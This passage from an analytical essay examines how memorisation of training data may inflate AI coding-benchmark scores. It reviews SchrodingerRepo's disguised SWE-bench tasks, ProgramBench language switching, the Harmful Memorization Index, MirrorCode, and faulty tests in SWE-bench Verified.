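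A model could fail a problem even when its training data contained a solution. One MBPP exercise is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten similar programs, but the model wrote a function that usually rounds down to a multiple of ten. It may never have learned to associate such simple code with that description.

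### Disguising the repository

Another way to estimate the effect of memorisation is to give a model the same tasks twice, once unchanged and once altered so that memorisation helps less. This avoids comparing two groups of tasks, but it works only if the change doesn't make the tasks harder for a model that hasn't memorised them.

Chen and colleagues made a test of this kind by disguising SWE-bench Verified. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, uses a translator to change names between the real repository and the version the agent sees. It splits names into parts and replaces each part consistently, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` also becomes `Ledger` in other names. The agent works with the new names, and the system converts the agent's changes back so that the benchmark's usual tests can grade them.

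Besides changing names, the system rewords the issue, reorders code and rewrites code. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version only if it still passed the tests that the original passed and still contained the bug. They tested most of the models with each change separately and with all four together. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
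|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Gemini's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, but that figure covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The fall would probably be smaller across all 500 tasks.

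GPT-5.4-mini beat GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 0.6 points on the disguised ones. Chance could explain a reversal this small. Still, disguising the tasks lowered the two models' scores by different amounts, which is how memorisation can distort a ranking.

To find the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence, Chen and colleagues used a separate recall test. Human experts showed each model an issue one piece at a time, without the repository, and checked whether its answers contained details the experts had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. But this includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it could have learned from the repository without seeing the fix. Each model gave specific code from the fix or details of the tests on at least 18% of tasks. The value of m in the inflation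 formula could therefore be 18% or 65%, depending on what counts as memorised.

The control with newer issues is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the disguise doesn't make tasks intrinsically harder. It tested only one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop in the control would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could mask.

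The number of steps the agent took is more persuasive, because it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer issues. If new names were confusing in every repository, the two increases should have been closer. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because the projects in SWE-bench Verified might be harder to navigate without familiar names, for example if they are larger.

The two models whose actions Chen and colleagues broke down used more than 80% of their additional steps to explore the repository for the relevant code, rather than to edit or test. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, then submitted the same fix. The limit was 250 steps, so some agents that could have written the repair may have failed disguised tasks because they ran out of steps.

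The drops of 6 to 14 points are therefore a better estimate of how much familiarity with these repositories helps than of the share of fixes that models recited. They could also understate the effect of memory, because an agent that recognises Django despite the new names could still remember how its developers fixed the bug.

### Requiring another programming language

The ProgramBench experiment that required models to use a different language from the original is a simpler test of the same kind. If reciting memorised code had been helping the models, this requirement should have lowered their scores. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 but rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models.

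The models' usual choice of language may explain much of this difference. When free to choose, GPT-5.4 wrote 79% of its solutions in Python, and none of the original programs is mainly in Python. The rule therefore affected at most 21% of its runs. If the 4.2% means percentage points, those runs would have had to improve by 20 points on average to produce the whole gain. Some of the gain probably came from chance or the change in instructions.

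Opus 4.7 and 4.6 used Python for only 14% and 20% of their solutions and favoured Rust and Go, the languages of many of the originals, so the rule forced them to change language more often. They may have lost the benefit of memorised source code, but they may also have switched to a language that suited the program less or that they used less well. Across all models, Python's share of solutions rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are bad at choosing the language that suits them, so a forced switch can help some and hurt others.

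The experiment needs a control to separate these explanations, such as applying the same rule to programs written after the models' training cutoff. If the Claude models' scores fell as much on those programs, the difficulty of switching languages would explain the drop. A much smaller drop would make remembered source code the more likely explanation. Measuring n-gram overlap in the unrestricted runs would also help, because any drop caused by losing recited code should be concentrated in the programs where overlap was high.

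### Changing what the code should do

Unlike SchrodingerRepo, which changes only a task's appearance, *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the task itself and keeps the appearance. If a model then writes something close to the old solution and fails, it may have relied on a familiar answer instead of responding to the changed task.

Researchers had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution and write a new task description to match, with wording as close as possible to the original. For example, a function that returned the three largest items might now have to return the three smallest. The experiment covered 378 short exercises from MBPP+ (an extended version of MBPP) and 1,140 harder tasks from BigCodeBench. Four programmers reviewed the rewritten tasks and judged 91% of those from MBPP+ and 79% of those from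 BigCodeBench to be about as difficult as the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements into a Harmful Memorization Index (HMI):

HMI = Sim × max(0, 1 − A_new / A_old)

Sim is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the *original* reference solutions, calculated as the mean of edit similarity and structural similarity. A_old and A_new are the shares of original and rewritten tasks that the model solves, so the second factor is the relative loss of accuracy. Multiplying the two factors keeps the index low when a model reuses familiar code successfully or when it fails with code that doesn't resemble the original solution.

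Llama 4 Maverick solved 48.6% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and about 29% of the rewritten ones, a relative loss of 40%. With an average similarity of 0.24, its HMI was 0.09. On MBPP+, it lost only 3% of its accuracy, and its HMI was 0.008.

New wording alone could lower accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues also had the original descriptions reworded without changing the task. On BigCodeBench, rewording caused an average relative loss of 0.05, compared with 0.46 when the logic changed. On MBPP+, rewording caused no loss and changing the logic caused a loss of 0.12, so wording explains little of the fall in accuracy.

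It is harder to tell whether the rest comes from memorisation. The rewritten solution differs from the original in only one piece of logic, so a correct answer to the new task should also resemble the original. High similarity to the original is therefore weak evidence that the model repeated the old answer. A better measure would compare the model's code with both the original and rewritten solutions, as Liang and colleagues did with the buggy and fixed versions of functions from SWE-bench.

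Averaging before multiplying creates another problem. Suppose a model solves every original task and half of the rewritten ones. Its correct answers to the rewritten tasks have a similarity of 0.8 to the original solutions, and its wrong answers have a similarity of zero. The index is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, even though no wrong answer resembles the original solution. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a version for individual tasks, which avoids this error. It takes the tasks the model originally solved and counts similarity only where the model fails the rewritten version. In this example, the task-level index is zero.

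A high HMI doesn't necessarily mean that a model memorised the tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the reference solutions to some BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original versions of the test tasks rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its HMI rose from 0.07 to 0.18. The fine-tuning did not include the test tasks, so it cannot have taught the model their answers. It probably made the model more inclined to follow familiar patterns. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that HMI doesn't establish whether a task was in the training data.

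HMI is still relevant to the claim about unseen software, because a model that doesn't adjust its code to small changes in a specification will do poorly on new work whether or not it memorised anything. But we can't get the value of c in the inflation formula from HMI.

### Programs that pass a memorisation screen

Researchers can also leave the tasks unchanged and check whether a model succeeds on those it seems not to have memorised. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation organisation METR, asks models to rebuild 25 existing programs without the source code or internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go, almost perfectly in 14 hours. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same work.

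Epoch AI screened the programs in MirrorCode for signs of memorisation. Models succeeded on several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it contributed. It expects the abilities measured by the benchmark to carry over to unseen code.

The successes on programs that passed the screen are stronger evidence than the failures on memorised programs, because they bear directly on whether a model can build a program it hasn't memorised. Their strength depends on what the screen can detect, since a model could fail to recite a program's source and still have learned its design well. The failures show only that memorisation was not enough. A memorised program could be so large that the model would fail with or without memorisation, or the model could have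 memorised only parts of it. Measuring how much memorisation contributes would again require an estimate of how hard the memorised programs are for a model that was not trained on them.

### Recalled solutions and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the most capable models. It gave two separate reasons the score was unreliable. Models could recall the benchmark's solutions, as in the experiment where questioning drew out the original fixes, and many of the tests were faulty. Ding and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models repeatedly failed and found that 59.4% had serious problems in their tests or descriptions that could cause correct solutions to fail.

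The 59.4% rate amounts to about 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It shouldn't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models had trouble with.

Although recall makes scores too high and faulty tests make them too low, the two errors can reinforce each other in comparisons between models. On the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter, a capable model that didn't remember the fix would probably choose another name and fail, while a weaker model that remembered the name could pass. If all 82 faulty tasks worked this way, a model without recall could score at most 83.6%. The real limit is probably higher, because some faulty tests may still accept an ordinary correct solution.

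Removing memorised tasks would leave the faulty tests in place. Repairing the tests would not stop models from recalling solutions, but it would remove one of the main advantages of recall, which is knowing details that the task leaves out. E2E-SWE tries to remove this advantage by requiring that every tested behaviour follow from the specification or from a standard convention. Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to judge 744 attempts by four models. It attributed at least one failed test to the task in 29 attempts. Discounting those tests would have turned 16 failures into passes and raised scores by an average of 2.2 points. That is more than the 1.3-point excess on Opus 5's high-containment tasks but well below the 10 points that memory could have added in the worst case.
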